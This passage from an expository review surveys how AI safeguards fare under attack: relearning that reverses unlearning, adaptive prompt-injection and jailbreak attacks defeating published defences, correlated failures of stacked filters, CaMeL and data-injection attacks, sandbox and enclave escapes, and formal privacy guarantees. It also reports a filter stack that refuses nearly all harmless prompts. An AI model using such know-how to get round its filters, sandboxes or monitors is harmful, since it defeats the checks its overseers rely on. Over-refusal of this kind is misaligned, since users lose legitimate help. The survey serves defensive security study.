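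Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why relearning is so easy in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. A model's activations vary strongly along a few directions and weakly along many others. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the strong directions, which many texts share, so retraining on almost any related text reverses the changes. In their measurements, retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change along the strong directions and much less along the weak ones. Their method, MCU, removes the strong directions from the unlearning loss so that training concentrates on the weak ones.

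They ran Deeb and Roger's test on questions about cyberattacks; the original model answered 57.6% of them correctly. MLP Breaking and CIR are earlier techniques by other researchers.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The result in the last row is a large improvement on the methods of 2024, since the model is only a few points above guessing, but most of the improvement comes from the earlier techniques. MCU added under one point to RMU's resistance and about six points to the best combination.

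Xiao and colleagues ran these tests themselves, using a standard attack that was not tailored to MCU. The method dates from May 2026 and is best treated as a censored case.

### Leaving the material out from the start

A stronger claim is that the model never trained on the dangerous material. Developers filter it out before pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from most of its data. If the filter works, fine-tuning on harmless examples can't recover the knowledge, because it isn't in the weights. An attacker has to find the material and train the model on it.

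*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, presents filtering training data as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into published language models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, reports that restoring the lost performance of the 6.9-billion-parameter model from *Deep Ignorance* took up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens. Undoing unlearning or refusal training takes orders of magnitude less. Still, the 2026 paper estimates that the fine-tuning would cost about $50 in computing time for an attacker who already had a suitable dataset.

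Filtering is also the usual safeguard for specialised biological models. The developers of Evo 2, which models genomes, left out viruses that infect plants, animals and other organisms with complex cells. The developers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), several of whose researchers worked on the study by Maiwald and colleagues, notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing a model's weights.

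Maiwald and colleagues tested how well this works by training protein language models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and these models learn by filling in hidden letters. The researchers measured how well each model filled in letters, predicted the effects of mutations, and predicted which parts of a folded protein touch.

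The filter mainly affected viral proteins. As the unfiltered models grew from the smallest size to the largest, their predictions about mutations improved for both viral and non-viral proteins. Models trained without viral proteins improved 99% as much on non-viral proteins but only about 36% as much on viral ones (plausible range 13% to 60%). The effect also varied between virus families. Retroviruses accounted for about three quarters of the largest model's decline in filling in missing letters, while predictions about mutations barely worsened for some other families, so an average can overstate the filter's effect on a particular virus.

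Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored average performance at every model size. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. That model needed three to six times as much computation as one about a fifth its size. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models, but even a hundredfold increase would leave it below $8,000. They trained each model only once and used a single design, so it is uncertain how the computation needed grows with size.

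AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The guarantee that a model was not pretrained on certain sequences still holds. But treating that guarantee as a reason to publish the weights assumes that nobody will fine-tune the model on those sequences, most of which are in public databases. That assumption failed for these models. The models needed data from a given viral family to do well on that family, which suggests that restricting access to the most dangerous data might work where filtering alone does not.

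## Filters and prompt-injection defences for language models

Developers who can't remove dangerous knowledge from a model can still try to block access to it. AI companies often add safeguards that work while the model is in use. Some are meant to stop jailbreaks by users, and others to stop prompt injection by outsiders who can put text in the emails, web pages or files that the model reads. Injection is most dangerous for agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or a payment system, because it can make them leak records or transfer money.

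### What the defences promise

The simplest defence is a filter, a separate and usually much smaller classifier that reads the model's input, its output, or both. If the filter flags a text, the system blocks it or returns a standard refusal. Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor all work this way. Adding a filter requires no changes to the model, and a single filter is meant to stop a wide range of attacks.

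Other designers try to make the model itself ignore injected instructions. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, for example with special symbols, so that the model can recognise it and ignore any instructions inside it. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. StruQ also gives the model its instructions and its data as two separate inputs. *StruQ* (2024) calls this arrangement "safe-by-design", by analogy with a defence against SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Databases can prevent that attack by receiving the command and the user's input separately, so that input can never become a command.

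*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains a weakness in the comparison between StruQ and a database. A database can enforce the separation of commands from data because its command language has a strict grammar. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and a language model only learns from training which input to obey, so StruQ is an empirical defence.

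Hidden checks rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. One example, MELON, compares two runs of the model and is called a "provable defense" in the title of its paper. Another, Data Sentinel, asks a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the suspect text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably taken control of it.

### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

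Nasr and colleagues tested 12 recent defences, including MELON and Prompt Sandwiching. They published the study in October 2025, and it appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference. They chose the defences to cover a wide range of techniques, so the sample is not random. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of known attacks.

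The study used four types of attacker. The first used the model's gradients, as in attacks on image classifiers, but this method is still unreliable for text and the team tried it on only one defence. The second was a language model that learned by trial and error which attacks worked. The third used a language model to vary the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 tries per case. The fourth was a crowd of more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes.

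The table gives results for seven of the eight defences the team tested with the automated search on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks for agents. It leaves out MetaSecAlign, which is a specially trained model rather than an addition to another one. The first three columns of figures are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
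|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported 2% attack success on AgentDojo, but the search raised it to 96%. Attacks on RPO, which adds an automatically optimised prompt to discourage jailbreaks, succeeded 98% of the time. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed every time, as did StruQ and Data Sentinel.

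PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but an agent using it completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it. Some of its resistance may come from blocking too much. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would stay as resistant if tuned to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

The results also depended on the model. With GPT-5 Mini, the search never succeeded more than 81% of the time, and Spotlighting and PIGuard each prevented more than a third of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The team believes that a larger budget would raise the success rates, but did not test this. All twelve results count as breaks because every defence gave far less protection than its designers had reported. PIGuard is best counted as partly broken, and most of the others as fully or almost fully broken.

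One objection is that the search received the filters' confidence scores, which a real outsider would rarely see. This objection is partly met by the human competition, where participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but nobody told them whether a defence was present. Both people and the search attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on each combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%.

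Most individual attempts failed, however. In one task with a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. That reduction would be valuable to a company facing occasional, unskilled attackers, but much less so against someone who can keep trying. Other defences were less effective. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard than with no defence, though differences in the participants' skill could explain this.

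An earlier study had come to the same conclusion with smaller models. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences against prompt injection, and their adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every one. On one of their two agents, the original attacks had succeeded only 9% of the time with no defence, far less often than the adaptive attacks did against the defended versions. A version of Protect AI's detector caught 61% of the original attacks but between 1% and 10% of the adaptive ones.

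This evidence is somewhat weaker than that of Nasr and colleagues. The attackers had full access to the models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and outsiders don't have that kind of access to commercial systems. Some of the eight defences were tips from online guides, such as warning the model to ignore outside commands, and nobody had claimed they offered much protection. Both studies tested Protect AI's detector and sandwiching, so together they cover 18 different defences.

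### Signs of improvement

The best evidence that safeguards have become stronger comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that attacks commercial models in partnership with the companies that make them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. For each system, the testers look for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. An expert took 10 minutes to find one for one system, using an attack that was already public. Finding one for another system, released six months later, took over 7 hours and required a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies defend against more heavily than almost anything else.

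The institute still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The fortyfold increase comes from comparing just two systems, and is that large partly because a known attack happened to work on the earlier one. Some increase is still believable, because companies had added new layers of protection in the meantime, including filters that monitor conversations as they happen.

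Progress has been very uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies on the institute's work, describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Some companies' latest models took around 30 minutes to jailbreak, while others took 5 hours. Greater intelligence seems to do little to make a model more resistant. In a public competition, models' scores on a standard test of ability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to the effort companies put into defences.

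Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for adaptive prompt-injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. In coding tasks, the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the figures would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, so the model must have resisted some attacks much more consistently than others. Narisetty and colleagues describe a failure rate that climbs "toward certainty", which goes beyond these figures, but 63% is still far too high for a guarantee. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

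Tests can also credit a filter with refusals that came from the model behind it. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two by counting how often the filter's standard refusal message appeared. When harmful requests were disguised, one text filter produced only 41% to 45% of all refusals, and the model produced the rest. The filter's share rose to 99% when the researchers showed it the plain request behind the disguise. A deployed filter would not have that information, but they found published testing software that supplies it by default.

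Filters also fail on requests in a form they cannot read. Two text filters in the same study blocked 100 and 81 of 100 harmful requests sent as text, but none of the same requests sent in such a form. A filter that could read both forms blocked 99 in each.

### Why stacking filters helps less than expected

Companies often use several filters, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Suppose three filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks. If they all miss the same attacks, the combination still misses 10%, the same as one filter alone.

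Real filters fall somewhere between these extremes. For two filters that miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that both miss as

p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, the share that both miss is 1% + ρ × 9%, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. That share is 1% if the misses are uncorrelated, but even a correlation of 0.4 raises it to 4.6%.

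*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards on 560 harmful actions that an agent might propose, such as deleting a database. Some of the safeguards were AI judges, language models that read each action and decide whether to allow it. Another was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for suspicious patterns in the text.

| Safeguards | Missed by each alone | Predicted if independent | Missed by both |
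|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Both judges missed the same action almost five times as often as multiplying their individual miss rates would predict, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. The rules' misses appeared to be independent of the judge's. Making one layer more accurate doesn't necessarily improve the combined defence. An expanded set of rules missed a fifth fewer actions than the original rules, but caught no more of the actions that a group of three judges had missed.

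These results probably overstate how well the rules work, because their designers tuned them on some of the test cases and added more rules when they missed other cases. On a collection from a field that the rules did not target, they missed 52.9% of harmful actions. The study also did not test an adaptive attacker, and anyone who knows the rules can word an action so that none of them applies.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven layers of protection around Vicuna-7B, an older open model, against adaptive attackers. Without protection, the main attack succeeded on 74% of harmful requests. One layer, a large filter, reduced this to 3% by itself, though a different attack later got past it 19% of the time. Five of the other six layers made no measurable difference.

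They then removed the strong filter and attacked the remaining six layers together. The attack succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 65% against the best of those layers alone. If it had succeeded only on the requests where every layer had failed separately, the rate would have been 47%. Multiplying the six separate success rates gives 14%, an even more misleading estimate, partly because it counts the model's own refusals six times. None of the four pairs of layers they attacked did better than the stronger layer in the pair did alone.

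Some of the overlap has little to do with the filters. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, and that this difference explained most of the correlation between layers other than the strong filter. On a model that refused more readily, it explained only about a third. Replacing one filter with a different type may therefore help less than a designer hopes.

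Every extra layer can also block legitimate requests. The unprotected model refused 8% of a set of harmless prompts, and the seven-layer version refused 83%. On another set, chosen to provoke unnecessary refusals, the seven-layer version refused 398 out of 400. It held attack success to 2%, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL in 2025 to limit what a model can do if an injection fools it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan. A quarantined model reads untrusted material but has no access to tools. An ordinary software interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of policies before each use of a tool.

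Suppose a user asks an agent to find an invoice and email the total to Ann. The privileged model writes a plan with three steps: find the invoice, extract the total, and send it to Ann. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's other files, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't add a step to the plan. The quarantined model might still report a false total, which the agent would then send to Ann.

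*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes two of CaMeL's designers, explains that separating the models guarantees control flow (which actions the agent takes, in what order and under what conditions) but does not protect data flow (the values those actions use). The policies are supposed to cover data flow, for example by forbidding the agent to send a private file to an address it found on a web page.

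According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL needed almost three times as much text processing as the undefended agent. Its designers also demonstrated side channels, through which private information can leak indirectly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL's plans inherit features of Python that prevent strong guarantees about where information goes. CaMeL's labels can also be wrong from the start if someone tricks the user into pasting untrusted text into a request.

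Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their study because it fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything from the attacker, so the attack was bound to fail in most of their test cases. Five of them had helped design CaMeL, which makes independent tests more important. Nasr and colleagues also warned that such designs suit only some tasks. For instance, an agent that has to follow instructions in an email can't plan every step before reading it.

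Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that use a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The plans needed about 41 tool calls instead of 5, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without CaMeL's separation. They also showed that misleading content on the screen could make an agent follow the wrong branch of its own plan, for example to a malicious website. They had left out CaMeL's policies because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could refer to.

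Attacks on data flow also threaten agents that work through ordinary tools. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that inject false information, such as a forged sender's name, instead of instructions. Against leading defences for agents, these attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time, while injected instructions succeeded less than 1% of the time. Choi and colleagues explain that separating the two models does not stop such attacks, because the quarantined model can pass false values into the plan. Policies based on where data came from can stop them, but only if they are very detailed, which makes them difficult to write for agents that use many tools. A successful attack of this kind on a design like CaMeL is best counted as a failed assumption, because the plan holds and the protection of data depends on sufficiently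 detailed policies.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026) still credits CaMeL with much better security than Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching. However, Narisetty and colleagues noted in June that no one had yet tested CaMeL and similar designs against a standard set of independent, adaptive attacks. They ran a small test on Progent, a related system that checks each use of a tool against fixed rules. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically to get round it did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. That was one handwritten attack on a small model, so it is weak evidence of how Progent would fare against a determined attacker. CaMeL's guarantee about control flow has not been broken so far, so it is a censored case.

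## Sandboxes and hardware isolation

CaMeL limits the damage a fooled model can do by controlling how it uses its tools. A sandbox applies the same idea to any program, including code that an AI agent writes and runs. It is meant to guarantee that the program can reach only what the operator has granted, such as one folder or one website. Unlike a filter, a sandbox should work without having to detect whether the program is malicious. The guarantee depends on the software and hardware that form the barrier.

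### What each barrier has to trust

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, files and devices. Ordinary programs use these by sending the kernel requests called system calls. The simplest sandbox limits a program to a list of allowed system calls. A container also gives the program its own view of files, processes and the network, but it shares the kernel of the machine it runs on, called the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on hardware simulated by a program called a hypervisor.

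Unlike a sandbox, which protects the host from a program, an enclave protects a program or a whole virtual machine from the host and the company that runs it. The processor does this by encrypting the memory of the program or virtual machine.

| Barrier | What has to be sound |
|---|---|
| Process limits | The shared kernel and the list of permitted requests |
| Container | The shared kernel and the software that sets up the container |
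| Virtual machine | The hypervisor and the parts of the host's kernel that serve it |
| Enclave | The chip maker's design and secret keys, and usually the physical security of the machine |

Some systems fall between these types. Google's gVisor runs containers on a substitute kernel, which handles most system calls itself and passes few to the host. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products for running AI-written code. The product built on Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, could send the host 55 kinds of system call, and gVisor could send 84. The product built on runc, the program that starts most containers, exposed all of the kernel's 400 or more. Exposing fewer calls gives an attacker fewer places to look for a flaw, though many of the calls may have none.

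### How often the barriers fail

Security researchers record software flaws in a public catalogue, where each gets a CVE number. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted the entries for each product's underlying engine over the two years to May 2026. They counted a flaw as an escape if it could lead out of the sandbox, even if nobody had published a complete attack.

| Engine | Type | Recorded flaws | Escapes |
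|---|---|---|---|
| runc | Container | 4 | 4 |
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 3 | 0 |
| Firecracker | Virtual machine | 2 | 2 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | Virtual machine | 2 | 1 |
| libkrun | Virtual machine | 0 | 0 |

Over runc's history of almost 11 years, 13 of its 16 recorded flaws were escapes, or about 1.2 a year. Three of the escapes were made public on the same day in November 2025. *Bulkhead* (2026) traces those three, and earlier runc flaws from 2019, 2021 and 2023, to one type of mistake, in which a program checks a file's location and something changes before the program uses the file. *Bulkhead* also lists flaws of this type in OpenClaw, a recent AI agent.

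Andronchik and Lokhmakov left libkrun out of their ranking because they found no academic study of it and no public programme of fuzzing, which is automated testing with large numbers of unusual inputs. For the same reason, the zero for libkrun is not evidence of safety.

The table also omits the Linux kernel, which had about 3,500 recorded flaws in the same two years. A container is exposed to every flaw that an ordinary program can trigger. Virtual machines avoid most of them because the code inside uses its own kernel, but they still depend on parts of the host's kernel. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* describes a 16-year-old flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. The flaw came to light in July 2026. Demonstration code was public, but nobody knew of any real attacks.

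A second case came in October. The cloud company Vercel runs each customer's code in a separate Firecracker virtual machine and had offered up to $50,000 for a single report of a serious flaw, according to IT Brief New Zealand. One researcher found that code inside Vercel's live sandboxes could read parts of the host's memory. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that the flaw was in the host kernel's networking code, not Firecracker. The researcher also took full control of a host, but only on his own machines. Vercel said no report had shown anyone reading a customer's data. The kernel's maintainers rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and their first fix was deliberately partial.

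This counts as a partial break for Vercel, because the promised separation failed in a working system. It is a failed assumption for Firecracker, since every virtual machine of this kind depends on the host's kernel being secure.

### The flaw in NVIDIA's container software

AI companies often run models in containers on NVIDIA's graphics processors. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit connects the containers to the processors. As a container starts, part of the toolkit runs on the host with high privileges and sets up files inside the container. A mistake at that stage can give the container access to the host.

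The security company Wiz found a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. Anyone who could supply the files a container starts from could use it to take over the host. Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024, according to Security Affairs' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw could allow access to the underlying host*, and NVIDIA published an advisory 25 days later. *Critical Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024), from CERT-EU, the computer security team for EU institutions, gives the flaw a severity of 9.0 out of 10 and lists every version up to 1.16.1 as affected. Wiz found several cloud providers vulnerable, and at some of them an attacker could have taken control of a cluster of machines that several customers shared.

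Version 1.16.2 only partly fixed the flaw. The remaining problem got its own CVE number, which INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025) dates to 12 February 2025. Version 1.17.4 fixed both problems, over five months after the first report. Wiz withheld the technical details until then.

The flaw also affected gVisor, although Wiz's method for getting from there to full control of the host needed changes on some systems. A stronger barrier around the container gives limited protection if the flaw is in privileged software outside it.

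Two more serious flaws followed. Wiz demonstrated one at a hacking contest in May 2025 and described it in *NVIDIAScape*. Lutra Security described the other in *CVE-2026-24260* (2026).

| CVE number | Made public | Severity | Repaired in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | 26 September 2024 | 9.0 | 1.16.2, incompletely |
| CVE-2025-23359 | 12 February 2025 | 8.3 | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | 15 July 2025 | 9.0 | 1.17.8 |
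| CVE-2026-24260 | 1 July 2026 | 8.5 | 1.19.1 |

Three of the four flaws are the same type of mistake that recurred in runc. NVIDIA fixed each one, so no single flaw is a reason to reject the toolkit, but the repetition suggests that more will be found.

Wiz concludes that containers "are not a strong security barrier" and advises companies to add at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. Wiz sells cloud security, so it stands to gain from such warnings, but runc's record supports the advice.

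Researchers found all of these flaws before any known attacker used them. On 6 December 2026, NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center, disclosed that an attacker had broken in through a flaw in an NVIDIA driver. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* reports that the attacker reached a container and that malicious code was later found on some hypervisors. NHN has not said which flaw the attacker used, so outsiders can't tell whether a patch already existed.

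### Model files that run code

For years, most PyTorch models came in Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions as well as the model's numbers. The computer carries out those instructions as it loads the file, so a malicious model file can take over a computer before anyone uses the model. Python's documentation warns users never to load a pickle from a source they don't trust.

Websites that host models responded with scanners such as PickleScan, which check files against a list of functions known to be dangerous. Like the filters for language models, these scanners can be evaded by an attacker who finds something the list leaves out. Researchers published several ways to bypass PickleScan in 2025, and its maintainers patched them.

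PyTorch offered a stronger guarantee with a loading mode that accepts only the kinds of data a model needs. In April 2025 its maintainers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that allowed a malicious file to run code even in that mode. The flaw broke the guarantee, since people used the mode to load files they didn't trust. It affected versions up to 2.5.1, and updating to version 2.6.0, released that January, restored the guarantee.

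A safetensors file holds only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so it has no instructions to run and nobody has to check it for malicious ones. A program that reads the file can still contain bugs.

### Slow updates and bad settings

For 15 of runc's 16 recorded flaws, the repair came out on the day the flaw became public. For the other, it came out 26 days later. Andronchik and Lokhmakov warn that these short delays don't show that the developers work quickly, because researchers usually keep a flaw secret until a repair is ready. Google's gVisor team has often released a repair 5 to 15 months before announcing the flaw.

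The time from private report to repair is more informative. It was 59 days for the 2025 toolkit flaw, according to Wiz's dates. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025), which appears to concern the same flaw, gives 5 June as the date NVIDIA received the report. That would make it 40 days.

Delays are longer when products don't include the fixes. Arrakis, one of the five products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared, had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days, during which 12 newer versions were released. Two of those fixed serious flaws, one public for about 90 days and the other for about a week. The version that customers of another product, e2b, install by default was 399 days old and had gone at least 44 days without the fix for a flaw that might allow an escape.

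At 1.2 escapes a year, a company that takes a month to install each runc update would spend roughly a tenth of its time exposed to a publicly known escape, or somewhat less because several were announced together.

Settings can also undo a sound design. The fifth product, Daytona, starts its containers in a privileged mode that turns off several of Docker's usual protections. This mode also blocks four of the seven additional safeguards that Andronchik and Lokhmakov considered, although the underlying engine, runc, supports all seven. Customers can't restore those four without editing Daytona's source code.

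Attackers can sometimes breach a sandbox that hasn't been misconfigured. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, cites a study in which about 57% of 88 common vulnerabilities could breach containers with default settings. Careful settings can still reduce the harm from a flaw. Docker repaired two flaws in its sandboxes for AI agents in September 2026. It told customers who couldn't update to avoid giving the sandbox write access to the host's folders, according to Security NEXT's *隔離実行環境「Docker Sandboxes」に複数脆弱性* (2026).

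It is hard to tell whether flaws or bad settings cause more sandbox failures, because CVE records cover flaws in published software, while a bad setting usually belongs to one company's installation and never gets a CVE number. CVE counts therefore probably understate how often sandboxes fail in practice.

### Enclaves and people who can touch the machine

A patch can restore a sandbox's guarantee if the design was sound and the flaw was in the code. Most failures of containers and virtual machines are of this kind. Enclaves have had such failures too, but they have also had design flaws that no patch to the code could fix. InstaHide had a design flaw, which Carlini and his colleagues exploited by recovering images from the encodings themselves.

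Companies sell enclaves to customers who don't want to trust the data centre. A hospital could send patient records to a model on a rented machine, and the machine's owner should be unable to read them. Before sending anything, the hospital's computer requests an attestation, a statement that identifies the software running in the enclave and confirms that the protection is on. The statement is signed with a secret key in the chip.

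Attackers have repeatedly defeated enclaves through software. These attacks count as breaks because enclaves are supposed to withstand a host whose software is hostile. A list by Unmitigated Risk, a security practitioner's blog, includes CacheWarp in 2023, the first software attack to defeat the integrity protection of AMD's SEV-SNP enclaves, and two attacks in 2024 on Intel's equivalent, TDX. Another attack that year extracted the weights of AI models. In early 2025 Google found that AMD's chips used a weak check on updates to their own internal instructions, so an attacker could load malicious ones. AMD could correct the check with an update.

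TEE.fail, an attack that researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published in October 2025, works even on fully updated machines. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker needs physical access to place a device between the processor and its memory and record the traffic. The Hacker News (2025) put the cost of the equipment at under $1,000, while earlier work had estimated about $170,000. Two similar attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared weeks earlier.

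The chips' memory encryption is vulnerable because the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted text, SC Media reports. Someone watching the traffic can't read the data directly but can see when a value repeats, and the researchers used these patterns to recover secret keys from both Intel's and AMD's enclaves.

Some of those keys sign attestations, and an attacker who has one can falsely attest that an unprotected machine is protected. NVIDIA's confidential computing for graphics processors relies on the same attestations, so the attacker could run a customer's AI model without protection while the customer's checks still passed.

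Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the problem. Both exclude physical attacks of this kind from their threat models, so TEE.fail counts as a failed assumption rather than a break. The failure is serious because customers often buy enclaves to guard against people such as the data centre's staff, who can open the machine. The exclusion was also easier to defend when the equipment for such attacks seemed much more expensive.

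An update can't change how chips already in use encrypt their memory. Enclaves still make attacks harder for an intruder who has only broken into the host's software. But they were also supposed to protect customers from the data centre itself, and customers who want that protection still have to trust its locks and staff.

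## Guarantees backed by mathematical proof

Chip makers' promises about enclaves excluded physical attacks, so customers who overlooked the exclusion had less protection than they thought. A mathematical proof also depends on assumptions, but it covers every attack within them. The two main guarantees of this kind in machine learning are differential privacy, which limits what a published result can reveal about one person, and certified robustness, which ensures that small enough changes to an input won't alter a classifier's answer.

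### What epsilon limits

Differential privacy ensures that one person's record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, leaving aside the small allowance δ. *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) also describes this in terms of an observer's beliefs. If an observer suspects that Ann's record is in the data, seeing the output can multiply the odds they give to its being there by at most e^ε, whatever else they know.

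| ε | Odds multiply by at most | A suspicion of 50% rises to at most | A suspicion of 1% rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 1.23 | 55% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 55 | 98% | 36% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

A guarantee with an ε of 8 can therefore be true and still assure Ann of very little privacy. These are upper limits, though, so an actual attacker may learn much less.

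The basic proof is short. Suppose a hospital counts its patients with a disease and adds random noise to the count before publishing it. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, in which the probability of noise of size t is proportional to e^(−ε|t|). Adding or removing one patient's record changes the true count by at most 1. If the count is 100 with Ann's record and 99 without it, any published number is at most 1 further from one count than from the other, so its probability differs between the two cases by a factor of at most e^ε.

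To train a neural network privately, engineers shorten each example's gradient if it exceeds a fixed limit, sum the gradients, and add noise in proportion to that limit. Each training step reduces privacy, and an accounting method calculates the total privacy loss.

### The certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get a similar guarantee for any image classifier. Their smoothed classifier adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs the original classifier on each, and returns the most common answer. If the leading class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, no change of total size below

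R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter that answer. Size here means straight-line distance, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle.

With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the two positions on the standard normal curve are 1.28 and −1.28. The radius is half of σ times the distance between them, which is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

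To prove the formula, Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier with those probabilities would be easiest to fool. With two classes, that classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. The boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations from the image, which is again 0.64, and an image moved that far gets each answer half the time. Every other classifier with the same probabilities is at least as hard to fool. The formula gives the largest radius that anyone can certify from the probabilities alone.

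In practice the probabilities are estimates. Researchers usually run the model on 100,000 noisy copies of the input and accept a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Even if every copy gets the same answer, the largest radius they can certify with that many copies is about 3.8σ.

Nobody has refuted either theorem with an attack that respects its assumptions. By contrast, nearly all empirical defences against adversarial examples failed when researchers re-tested them. Systems that rely on the two theorems have still failed, for several reasons.

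### Rounding

The privacy proof assumes that the noise can take any value. But a computer can store only certain numbers, and the usual method of generating Laplace noise skips some of those. Mironov explains the danger with a simpler case, in which the noise added to a count is always even. Anyone can then tell a true count of 100 from one of 99 by checking whether the published number is even or odd, however large the noise is.

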